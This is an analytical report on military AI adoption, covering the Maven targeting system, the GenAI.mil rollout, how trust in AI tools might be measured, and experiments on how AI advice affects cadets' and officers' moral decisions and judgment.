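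Stassis (2026) reports in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* that former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall expects simulations and exercises to be just as important for trust in the drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters.

Probasco also gives the comparison that Kahn and colleagues later repeated, between the corps' targeting cell of about 20 people and the Iraq war cell with more than 2,000. The result is impressive, but it doesn't mean that Maven does the work of 1,980 people:

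- The corps achieved it in exercises, while the earlier cell worked in a war.
- The 20 are the people in the targeting cell, and the 2,000 may include people who supported the earlier one from outside. The corps had outside help too, from developers and from whoever ran the satellites and data feeds.
- Satellites, networks and weapons all changed in the two decades between them.
- The corps had practised together for years under an officer whom colleagues called one of the country's best artillerymen.
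- The comparison is about efficiency, so it doesn't show how many targets either cell got wrong.

Soldiers who had asked for changes to Maven and got them probably did come to trust it more, but the targeting cell's greater speed doesn't prove this, because speed doesn't measure trust.

The Army next wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people decide separately, each person has 72 seconds per decision.

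### When accepting is the easiest step

Maven saves people a lot of drudgery. CSIS reports that Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Cukor was speaking loosely and has reason to be proud of the system, but even if the real share spent on analysis was several times higher, better software could free hours for analysis.

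In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a target that the AI has detected, compares the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, orders the strike and watches the result, all on one screen. CSIS concludes from features like these, and from people's ability to check the AI's labels, that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". This is an inference from how the software works, and supporting it would require comparing the decisions people make with and without Maven.

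Removing manual steps can also remove checks on the quality of decisions. The manual transfers that Maven replaced were slow and must have introduced mistakes, but each one also meant that another person looked at the target. If five people handled each detection, and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of noticing a wrong one, together they would catch about 41 per cent of the errors. If only one person handled it, that person would have to be about four times as good at noticing errors to match that rate.

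Nobody designed those transfers as a safeguard, so nobody is likely to list them among the things the new software has to replace.

Small details of the screen also affect how officers use AI. If approving a target takes one click and rejecting it opens a form that asks for reasons, a tired officer will approve more targets, even without trusting the recommendations any more than before. Developers could make the two choices equally easy, or ask for a reason in both cases.

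Repeated use can't correct these errors unless people learn how their decisions turned out. Maven can store strike damage assessments, which should help. But an assessment may show only that a missile destroyed the building it was aimed at, and a user who reads that on every file will grow more confident whether or not the buildings were the right ones.

### Use by order

The corps could adapt Maven to its needs. Most of the units that have received it since then have to adapt to Maven.

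On 9 March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, wrote in a memo that Maven would become a programme of record, which gives it a formal place in the Pentagon's budget. The budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related network. Feinberg also called for AI-enabled decisions to be "the cornerstone" of the plan to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. But according to CSIS, Congress's audit agency had found in April 2025 that the Pentagon lacked a framework to guide that plan and had "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned". Other units may therefore not have learned what the 18th Airborne Corps discovered about making the software fit existing work.

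Removing the alternatives to a system comes close to ordering people to use it, which funding alone does not do. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that by September Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. The department is extending it to supplies, readiness and budgets. An analyst whose old system has been replaced has to use Maven and may have no fallback if the network fails.

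Pressure explains only part of the growth. Garciga, an Army official, told DefenseScoop that use of Maven and another Palantir system had spread to platoons in some cases, and that exposure to the technology had driven much of the growth. That fits the experience of the Auto-GCAS pilots, though the exposure Garciga described includes the Army's own outreach to commands.

Stanley also said that the organisations that have done best with AI are changing how they operate, not just automating what they already do. This is an argument against fitting AI to existing work, and he has a point. Commanders who once waited hours for a satellite image now get one in minutes with possible targets marked. A procedure built around the wait no longer makes sense, and a tool that fitted it perfectly would preserve the delay.

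Before a unit that is redesigning its work around AI drops a step from a procedure, it needs to know whether the step exists because of an old technology or to guard against human mistakes. Scarlet Dragon let the corps try new procedures on practice targets, where a flawed one did little harm.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for chatbots and other commercial AI, has spread much faster than Maven. In *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said 80,000 personnel were using commercial AI tools in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June 2026. That is about 43 per cent of the department's 3.5 million people. The percentage in the title is so large mostly because few people had such tools at the start, and Michael's figures don't distinguish people who tried a chatbot once from those who use one all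 day.

Michael gave the example of an annual report to Congress that would take staff 200 hours to write but that AI could draft in five. Another official said his short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil for such a report and told him it was the best they had written in five years. The team was judging its own work, and Rogelberg notes that the quality of the output is still an open question. People might also use AI for these reports simply because they dislike writing them. Such use is weak evidence of trust, because trust involves some risk and a clumsy paragraph in a report to Congress carries very little.

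The Air Force wants to go further, with AI agents that carry out tasks over several steps instead of just answering questions. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* calls for an "AI-first force" and a move from "deliberate experimentation" to use across the whole organisation. Some of the work is routine. In *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, a panel held by the Air & Space Forces Association (AFA), Colonel Timothy Helfrich describes Microsoft Office as the "weapon system" of people who buy equipment, and suggests that agents could fetch the data they need for documents and reports.

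Agents are harder to fit into existing work than chatbots. A chatbot's user reads the draft before sending it. An agent that gathers data and files a report needs permission to enter several systems, and someone has to decide who is responsible for what it does there. Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that getting leaders and operators comfortable with agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions.

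Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, favours starting with narrow uses. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he argues that operators in these cases have a fairly good sense of what the results should look like and can check the AI against it. This is a sensible way to let operators benefit from experience, as Auto-GCAS pilots did, but it is harder to do if every office has to adopt AI agents at once.

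### Better evidence than logins

Neither logins to these tools nor Maven's user count shows whether people trust the software or opened it because the map they needed was no longer available elsewhere. Support for the technology doesn't establish trust either, since senior officers in one of Lushenko's surveys supported one kind of AI warfare more than they trusted it.

Armed forces could collect several kinds of data that would tell them more.

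| What to record | What it could reveal | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How often users override the tool when it is right and when it is wrong | Whether they can tell good advice from bad | Somebody has to establish the right answer afterwards |
| Workarounds, such as private spreadsheets or phone calls to confirm a result | Poor fit, or distrust of a particular function | People hide them, and some are sensible precautions |
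| Use when another method is equally available | Whether people prefer the tool | They may prefer it only because it is quicker |
| How often users switch the tool off, and when | Conditions in which they find it useless or dangerous | A unit may forbid switching it off |

Workarounds are especially informative because people seldom bother with them for no reason. In a survey of civilian workers by the software company WalkMe, cited by Rogelberg, more than half had bypassed AI tools and done the work by hand, and only 9 per cent said they trusted AI with complex tasks. Military users may differ, but the number of accounts wouldn't show whether they do, because an analyst who exports every Maven detection to a spreadsheet and checks it there still counts as an active user.

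GenAI.mil already allows a limited test of free choice, because its users can now pick between Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. Oliverio reports an official as saying that Gemini suits searching and ChatGPT suits work with text. Users' choices will show which model they prefer for which job, but not how many would rather do the job themselves.

When trust is measured also matters. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights between 2021 and 2023 with an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. They argue that lists of factors are static, while trust rises and falls as those factors change. A survey on the day a unit receives a tool would miss later changes in trust, such as those after the tool's first failure.

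### Telling fit apart from performance

Even good records of use wouldn't show whether people kept using a tool because it suited their work or because it was usually right. The two are hard to separate in the case of Auto-GCAS. A false alarm is a failure of performance, since the aircraft wasn't about to crash, and of fit, since it interrupts the pilot. The same engineers removed the false alarms, chose the familiar manoeuvre and achieved the clean test record, so the interviews can't show how much the pilots would have trusted an equally reliable system that pulled up three seconds too early.

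*Examination of factors related to pilot acceptance behaviors* (2019) reports a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots. It found a medium-sized link between how easy pilots thought Auto-GCAS was to use and how useful they thought it was, and a strong link between how useful they thought it was and their use of it. Ease of use therefore seems to matter, partly because it makes a system more useful. But all the answers came from one survey, and a pilot who likes the system will tend to rate it highly on everything. Ease of use is also only one part of fit.

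An experiment could better isolate the effect of fit. Researchers would give every unit the same recognition model with the same error rate. A random half of the units would get it inside the software they already use, and the other half would get it on a separate screen and have to retype the results. Any difference in trust or use between the two groups would then come from fit.

The researchers should also analyze correct and incorrect detections separately. If the units with the integrated version accept more of both, good fit has made them more willing to accept detections without improving their judgment. If they accept more correct detections and fewer incorrect ones, they have used the time they saved to check. The 18th Airborne Corps' exercises would suit this test because they already bring soldiers, developers and practice targets together every 90 days.

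## Does AI support human judgment or take its place?

AI supports an officer's judgment when the officer still decides what a plan should achieve and what losses are acceptable, and replaces it when the officer only confirms choices the software has already made. The same tool can do both, even in a unit where it fits the work well. In experiments, AI advice changed some cadets' moral choices and made cadets feel less responsible for their decisions, but several effects were small, easily reversed or absent. The fear that officers will forget how to decide without AI is still based mostly on argument.

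### Three ways to replace a planner

Comparing courses of action is one of a military staff's main jobs. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the staff of a battlegroup (a fighting force of several hundred soldiers or more) develop possible plans, and the commander, who has around twenty years' experience, analyses them and directs the final one. Suppose six staff officers spend a day drawing up and comparing three plans to capture a town, and the army then gives them software that does the same work in minutes.

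The army might cut four of the six jobs. Or it might keep all six officers but leave them to rubber-stamp the software's preferred plan, with little to do except glance at it and pass it on. Replacement can also happen more slowly through deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. After some years with the software, the officers may no longer be able to compare plans well without it, and they may only find this out when jamming cuts off the server.

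Any of these can happen without the others. If four of the six officers leave, but they spent their days formatting slides and the two who stay argue over every plan, the unit has lost jobs but not much judgment. If all six stay but approve plans without questioning them, the unit has lost judgment even though the number of jobs is the same.

Over a career, though, AI that supports an officer's judgment can end up replacing it. A junior officer who compares plans unaided 30 times a year has done it 150 times after five years, but only 15 times if software handles nine comparisons in ten. A commander's twenty years of experience include this junior work, and an army that automates it may not notice the missing experience until those officers take command.

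There are also good reasons to cut headquarters staff. Ares & Athena's *Coup d'oeil or coup d'AI?*, which a British Army research centre published in 2024, asks whether today's big headquarters can survive when the enemy can see so much of the battlefield. A smaller headquarters is harder to find, and fewer people die if a missile hits it.

### Does cheap prediction make judgment more valuable?

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that relying on AI will make people more important in war. They draw on the economic principle that when a technology makes one thing cheaper, the things people use alongside it become more valuable. According to Georgia Tech's summary of the paper, machine learning does this for prediction, but a decision also needs data, judgment and action. Judgment here means working out how best to act on one's goals and values.

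In the town example, AI might predict that a direct assault will take six hours less than going around the town but cause 20 more casualties. Somebody still has to decide whether saving six hours is worth 20 casualties. If the software can make such predictions for fifty plans instead of three, people have more of these decisions to make.

*Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a version of the argument for general readers in The National Interest, adds that technologies that replace some human tasks usually create demand for other human tasks. It predicts that armies that adopt AI will become more complex and give junior staff more responsibility. Goldfarb and Lindsay don't expect this to go smoothly, because good data or clear judgment is often lacking in war.

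However, a ranked list of plans already contains judgments about what matters. Here are invented scores for three plans, from 1 (worst) to 10 (best).

| Plan | Speed | Safety of own troops | Safety of civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight through the town | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Go round by the northern ford | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Wait for dark and go in on foot | 3 | 8 | 7 |

To rank the plans, the software has to decide how much each column counts.

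| Weight on speed, own troops and civilians | Straight through | Northern ford | On foot at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30 and 20 per cent | **6.9** | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| 30, 30 and 40 per cent | 5.7 | **6.5** | 6.1 |
| 20, 50 and 30 per cent | 5.7 | 6.1 | **6.7** |

The predictions are the same in every row, yet each plan ranks first in one of them. A commander who sees only the ranking doesn't know that driving through the town came first because civilian safety counted for a fifth of the total. If the software used those weights to pick the best three plans out of fifty, the plan a more cautious commander would have chosen may not be on the list.

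Goldfarb and Lindsay could reply that the weights are still human judgment because somebody chose them. But a contractor's engineer who had never heard of this town may have set them two years earlier. If the software learned its preferences from past plans, perhaps nobody chose them on purpose. The economic argument shows that judgment becomes more valuable, but not that there will be enough of it or that the officer in charge will exercise it.

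The argument is a decent reason to doubt that AI will replace headquarters staff, but it does little to ease the worry that they will approve its output without properly checking it.

Designers could help by showing the commander the weights and letting them change the weights and see how the ranking changes. The commander would also need a way to set limits that no score can override. In a weighted sum, enough speed can offset almost any number of civilian deaths, but the law forbids some attacks no matter how fast they are.

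Planners can also leave out whatever is hard to count. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* retells a historian's joke about Pentagon officials who, in 1967, fed a computer the numbers of ships, tanks, helicopters and everything else they could quantify, then asked when they would win in Vietnam. After the weekend they found a card that read "You won in 1965". A planning tool that counts only forces and ammunition would make the same mistake.

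### When AI makes the plan

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote about machines that predict, but some AI, such as the planning tool in the trial at Nellis Air Force Base, now also drafts plans. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), whose contributors include a researcher at South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, sets out a design for automating this planning.

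*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) describes artificial commanders trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In a partly realistic simulated mission, they did much better than human players and methods based on military doctrine, even though they had no expert knowledge programmed into them.

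Reinforcement learning fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's account fairly well, because somebody has to define the reward, which amounts to stating the aim. Language models fit it less well, because a staff can ask a chatbot for a plan without stating any aims or costs, and the answer will contain some anyway.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe an exercise at the US Army War College on 1 July 2025 in which Army strategists in training had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Donovan, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, recommended a much more aggressive policy than the students finally proposed. How aggressive to be is the kind of question that Goldfarb and Lindsay would leave to people.

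A planning team in another War College game, on 18 July, had more trouble. The organisers had discouraged using AI at the start, but the team asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team realised this about half an hour into play, and one member still defended the plan: "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

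They rightly call this evidence anecdotal. People also cling to the first plan a colleague suggests, and a single game can't show whether a machine's plan is harder to abandon. But the order of events probably mattered. The West Point cadets whom Kahn and colleagues tested seldom followed wrong advice, and they had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. Wilcox and Metcalf similarly recommend that planners think a problem through before putting it to a model.

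They also make the stronger claim that current AI can't do a kind of reasoning that command requires, and Hunter and Bowen argue the same in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*. Machine learning generalises from past cases (induction), but command requires forming a good explanation of a situation that may have no precedent (abduction). Hunter and Bowen hold that more data or computing power won't give machine learning this ability.

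The War College's evidence for this is weak. In the cyberattack exercise, Donovan never suggested that the crisis might affect Taiwan, which Wilcox and Metcalf attribute to its inability to reason abductively. But the students, who were human strategists, never raised Taiwan either. Only the lead facilitator, who had watched earlier classes do the exercise, noticed. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, so its failure is poor evidence about what newer models would suggest.

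Hunter and Bowen's argument doesn't depend on any one model, so a better model doesn't automatically refute it. Its weak point is the inference from how a system learned to what it can do. A system trained on past cases may still combine them into an explanation that is new to the staff using it. Exercises could measure whether the AI raises important things the staff had missed and how often it misses things they would have caught, which are the practical questions for an officer.

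*Fighting with Data*, an Army War College monograph, argues that this new human role needs a new standard of trust. Commanders would ask whether a system fits its environment well enough to produce useful understanding and support sound judgment, rather than rely on its past performance or transparency. That makes sense for planning, where there is often no right answer to score the system against, but a commander would still want to know how its earlier plans turned out.

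### What British practitioners expect

The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) looks at battlefield command in the United Kingdom, drawing on earlier research and interviews with defence practitioners, legal experts and people who lead the adoption of AI. The interviewees see the appeal of a more agile headquarters with a better view of the battle. But the study predicts that AI will reshape how forces operate, how they equip their command posts and how military people see themselves, rather than take over command in steady steps.

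Several of the problems the study identifies concern who exercises judgment. Private companies play a large part in military AI, so a company may choose the weights in a planning tool. Someone must be legally accountable for a decision, which is a reason to keep a human in the job even if that person only rubber-stamps. The study also discusses the "datafication of war", the growing tendency to turn what happens on the battlefield into data. A commander who gets used to this may overlook things that no sensor records, such as how tired a unit is.

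The study's title says only that the general will stay. The general's six planners are easier to replace, and the study's prediction about command posts could mean fewer planners. The British Army's *Leading in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* offers the hopeful view that automation will free leaders for more valuable thinking. It might, but they could instead spend the time producing more plans.

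These are the expectations of informed people, many of whom will help decide what happens, rather than measurements of how AI has affected any British staff.

### What AI advice did to cadets' moral choices

Choosing between plans is partly a moral decision, because the plans put different people at risk. Several experiments have tested whether AI changes such decisions by people in military training.

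Salatino, a researcher at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, and her colleagues ran three experiments in which participants played drone operators and decided whether to attack. In the hard cases, an attack would kill enemies but might also harm people the operator wanted to protect. In the easy cases, one answer was plainly right.

The researchers studied the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its consequences. They asked participants how responsible they felt. In two of the experiments they also used an indirect measure, based on the finding that an action and its result seem closer together in time when people feel they caused the result.

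*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) tested 31 Belgian cadets with a simple radar display. If they left an enemy alone, five allies would die, but if they attacked, they might hit allies nearby. The cadets worked without help, with information about enemies and risks, or with a recommended decision. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) compared an aggressive AI, a conservative AI and no AI. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) gave 36 cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with and without AI advice.

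| Experiment | Choices | Felt responsibility | Indirect measure of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar display | No effect on how often cadets attacked; slightly more choices that minimised allied losses with a recommendation (96%) than with information alone (93%) | 84 without help, 72 with information, 59 with a recommendation | No effect of AI; lower in hard cases |
| Aggressive or conservative AI | AI input influenced decisions in hard cases | Lower with both AIs | Higher in hard cases |
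| Time pressure | No effect of AI or time pressure reported on how often participants attacked | 75 without AI, 69 with it | Not used |

Felt responsibility fell all three times, which makes this the most consistent result. The size of the fall is less certain. The scale in the time-pressure experiment ran from −100 to 100, so people who rated themselves at 69 still felt very responsible.

The effects on choices are harder to reconcile, and the way the researchers counted may explain part of the difference. Suppose an AI recommends attacking in half of the hard cases and holding fire in the other half. If everybody obeys it, the overall attack rate will be 50 per cent, which is near the cadets' rate without help, so the overall rate can barely change even when many people obey the AI. Comparing an aggressive AI with a conservative one avoids this problem, and the experiment that found an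 influence on hard decisions made this comparison.

Participants also felt slightly less responsible when they had only 4 seconds (71 versus 73). Salatino and colleagues take this as evidence that time pressure makes people rely too much on machines. It is weak evidence, because people can feel less responsible without following the machine more often.

The indirect measure deserves little weight because it gave opposite results for hard cases in the two experiments that used it, and a programming flaw may have distorted the radar version. Cadets may also be unusual, since *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* found signs that junior cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians even when they could choose freely and no AI was involved.

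Feeling less responsible may not be a mistake, either, since a person who decides on advice does share the decision with the adviser. The worry is that such a person will take less care. Some writers call this moral buffering, where people use the machine to shield themselves from guilt.

Civilian experiments give this worry some support. Scientific American reports a study with thousands of participants in which people cheated more when they delegated a task to AI, especially when they could instruct it without explicitly asking it to cheat. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in dividing money gave significantly less to the other person. People who usually put others first were more likely than selfish people to involve it, which fits the idea that they had more guilt to avoid. Neither study concerns soldiers, who don't profit from a strike. But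 a commander who tells a planning tool to put speed first similarly accepts more civilian deaths without having to say so.

### Advice that reversed itself

Tossell and colleagues found clearer evidence of influence in a study of 62 US cadets, who had to decide how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing all the soldiers would mean about six million deaths, and sacrificing all the civilians about four million. Most cadets began with a compromise, but many changed their decision after receiving the AI's advice, then changed it again when the advice changed.

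Of the 30 cadets who changed their position when the adviser urged them to minimise total deaths, 16 returned to exactly their original position after it urged them to minimise civilian deaths. Tossell and colleagues describe the other 14 as having made a lasting change. But only one cadet in the whole study finished more willing to sacrifice civilians than at the start, while about a third finished more protective of them. The advice to minimise civilian deaths therefore had more lasting effect than the advice to minimise total deaths, which had almost none.

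The cadets moved back because they got the opposite advice. The study therefore doesn't show that a machine's influence fades with time, and a cadet who heard only the first recommendation might have stuck with it. The study also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some of the movement may have come from being asked again.

The robot changed about as many minds as the human did, but the groups had only 41 and 21 cadets, so the data are compatible with a true difference of 25 percentage points in either direction. The cadets' written comments are more revealing. Several in the robot group rejected the machine's moral authority outright, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Hardly anyone in either group said they were simply following the adviser. Cadets mostly explained their answers by the number of deaths or the innocence of civilians, even when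 they had just changed their answer in the direction of the advice.

### Labels that made no difference

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the design of the Australian experiments with on-screen labels in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*. Each of 81 trainee officers played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. They could shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those recognition software produces, and these labels were sometimes wrong. The other clips had no labels.

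Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed how often the trainees made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees preferred to trust their own eyes, and point out that the researchers had warned them the labels could be wrong.

But the trainees often misjudged what they saw. In one set of clips, a stranger came out of a cabin with either a rifle or a camera. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, as their format suggests, the trainees chose correctly about 93 per cent of the time when it was a rifle but only about 29 per cent when it was a camera, so they shot most of the people holding cameras. With lower-resolution video, the figures for correct choices were about 82 and 14 per cent.

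Correct labels could therefore have prevented many wrongful killings, but they didn't measurably do so. This is disappointing for anyone who expects better information on a screen to be enough to protect civilians, though it offers some reassurance to those who fear that soldiers will believe whatever the screen shows.

Neither conclusion is firm. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a change of around ten percentage points when a decision is close to 50-50. They also average the labels' effect across rifles and cameras, so labels could have helped with one and hurt with the other. And a warning given minutes before a test may matter more than one a soldier heard in training a year ago.

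### Would officers lose the ability to decide?

Moral deskilling means losing the capacity for moral judgment because a machine has taken over the practice of it. Dobos and colleagues trace the term to the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, develop the idea for commanders and staffs in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They start from Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just acts.

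On this account, practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and act well on it, is a habit. Officers practise it when they weigh up plans every week, but if they accept the software's ranking every week, they practise deference instead. This can weaken their practical wisdom even if the AI is more accurate than they are, and an accurate AI may do more damage because it gives them less reason to think. But Ringquist and Thompson say it would be imprudent for officers to ignore useful tools.

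All of this is argued rather than measured. Ringquist and Thompson discuss Israel's use of AI in Gaza but don't address whether it deskilled the leaders involved. The closest measurements concern other skills. Salatino and colleagues cite research in which people who worked with automation lost skill or did worse when they returned to manual control. Moral judgment may hold up better, since officers make moral decisions about their soldiers, colleagues and families every day, whatever software they use at work. But the skill of weighing lives under pressure may fade quickly, because they don't practice it in daily life.

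The case that AI reduces harm also rests more on argument than on data. Dobos and colleagues summarise the argument that software that spots a weapon or a civilian faster than a person can should prevent mistakes, and that soldiers with proper support are more likely to behave well than those who feel overwhelmed. But the labels in their own experiment did not measurably reduce mistakes, and Airwars found no evidence that early targeting AI reduced harm in Somalia.

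Both cases could be right at once. Suppose, for illustration, that officers make 10 serious errors in 100 decisions without AI and 4 with it, but that after years of relying on it they would make 20 without it. If the AI is available for 90 decisions in 100, they make 5.6 errors overall, compared with 10 before they had it. In this example, deskilling outweighs the benefit only if the AI is unavailable for more than about 37 decisions in 100.

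That sum may favour AI more than a real war would. Jamming and surprise are most likely in the worst moments of a battle, so the decisions that officers face alone may be the ones where errors do the most harm. Deskilled officers would also be worse at catching the AI's mistakes when it is working, which would raise the figure of 4. For an Aristotelian, an officer's character also has value in itself, which the total leaves out.

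Armies could find out at little expense whether officers are getting worse at comparing plans unaided. Once a month, a staff could compare plans before opening the software and keep the results. The officers would get practice, and after a year or two the results would show any decline.

### Fear of replacement and trust

An officer who expects an AI tool to take over their job has a motive to distrust it, or at least to say they do. It is unclear whether many officers react this way. Lushenko's experiment with senior American officers varied nine features of military AI, but none concerned the respondent's own job. His respondents were also the wrong people to ask, because future generals and admirals have less to fear than the analysts and planners who work for them.

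Fear could also increase use, since a planner worried about keeping up may use the software constantly without trusting it. A worried planner may also be a good critic, motivated to look for flaws such as a plan that ignores the fuel supply. Some distrust has nothing to do with jobs. The cadets who rejected a computer's moral advice objected to the idea of a machine giving it, and the British study's reference to military identity suggests that officers may feel similarly about command.

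High trust probably makes replacement easier. A commander who is sure the software's plans are good will see less point in employing six people to compare them, and officers who share that confidence will check less and practise less. Calibrating their trust wouldn't remove the danger, because people are most tempted to hand work to the tool that most deserves trust. This is also reasoning rather than a finding. The Belgian and Australian experiments measured decisions during a test, and Tossell and colleagues did not examine whether three months with an adviser had made their cadets better or worse at working without one.

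AI can replace people whether or not its users trust it, because budget cuts can eliminate jobs and orders can make a tool compulsory. The Pentagon cut its civilian-protection staff and developed an AI assistant to speed up their work, and it didn't first have to show that the people who relied on those staff trusted the assistant.
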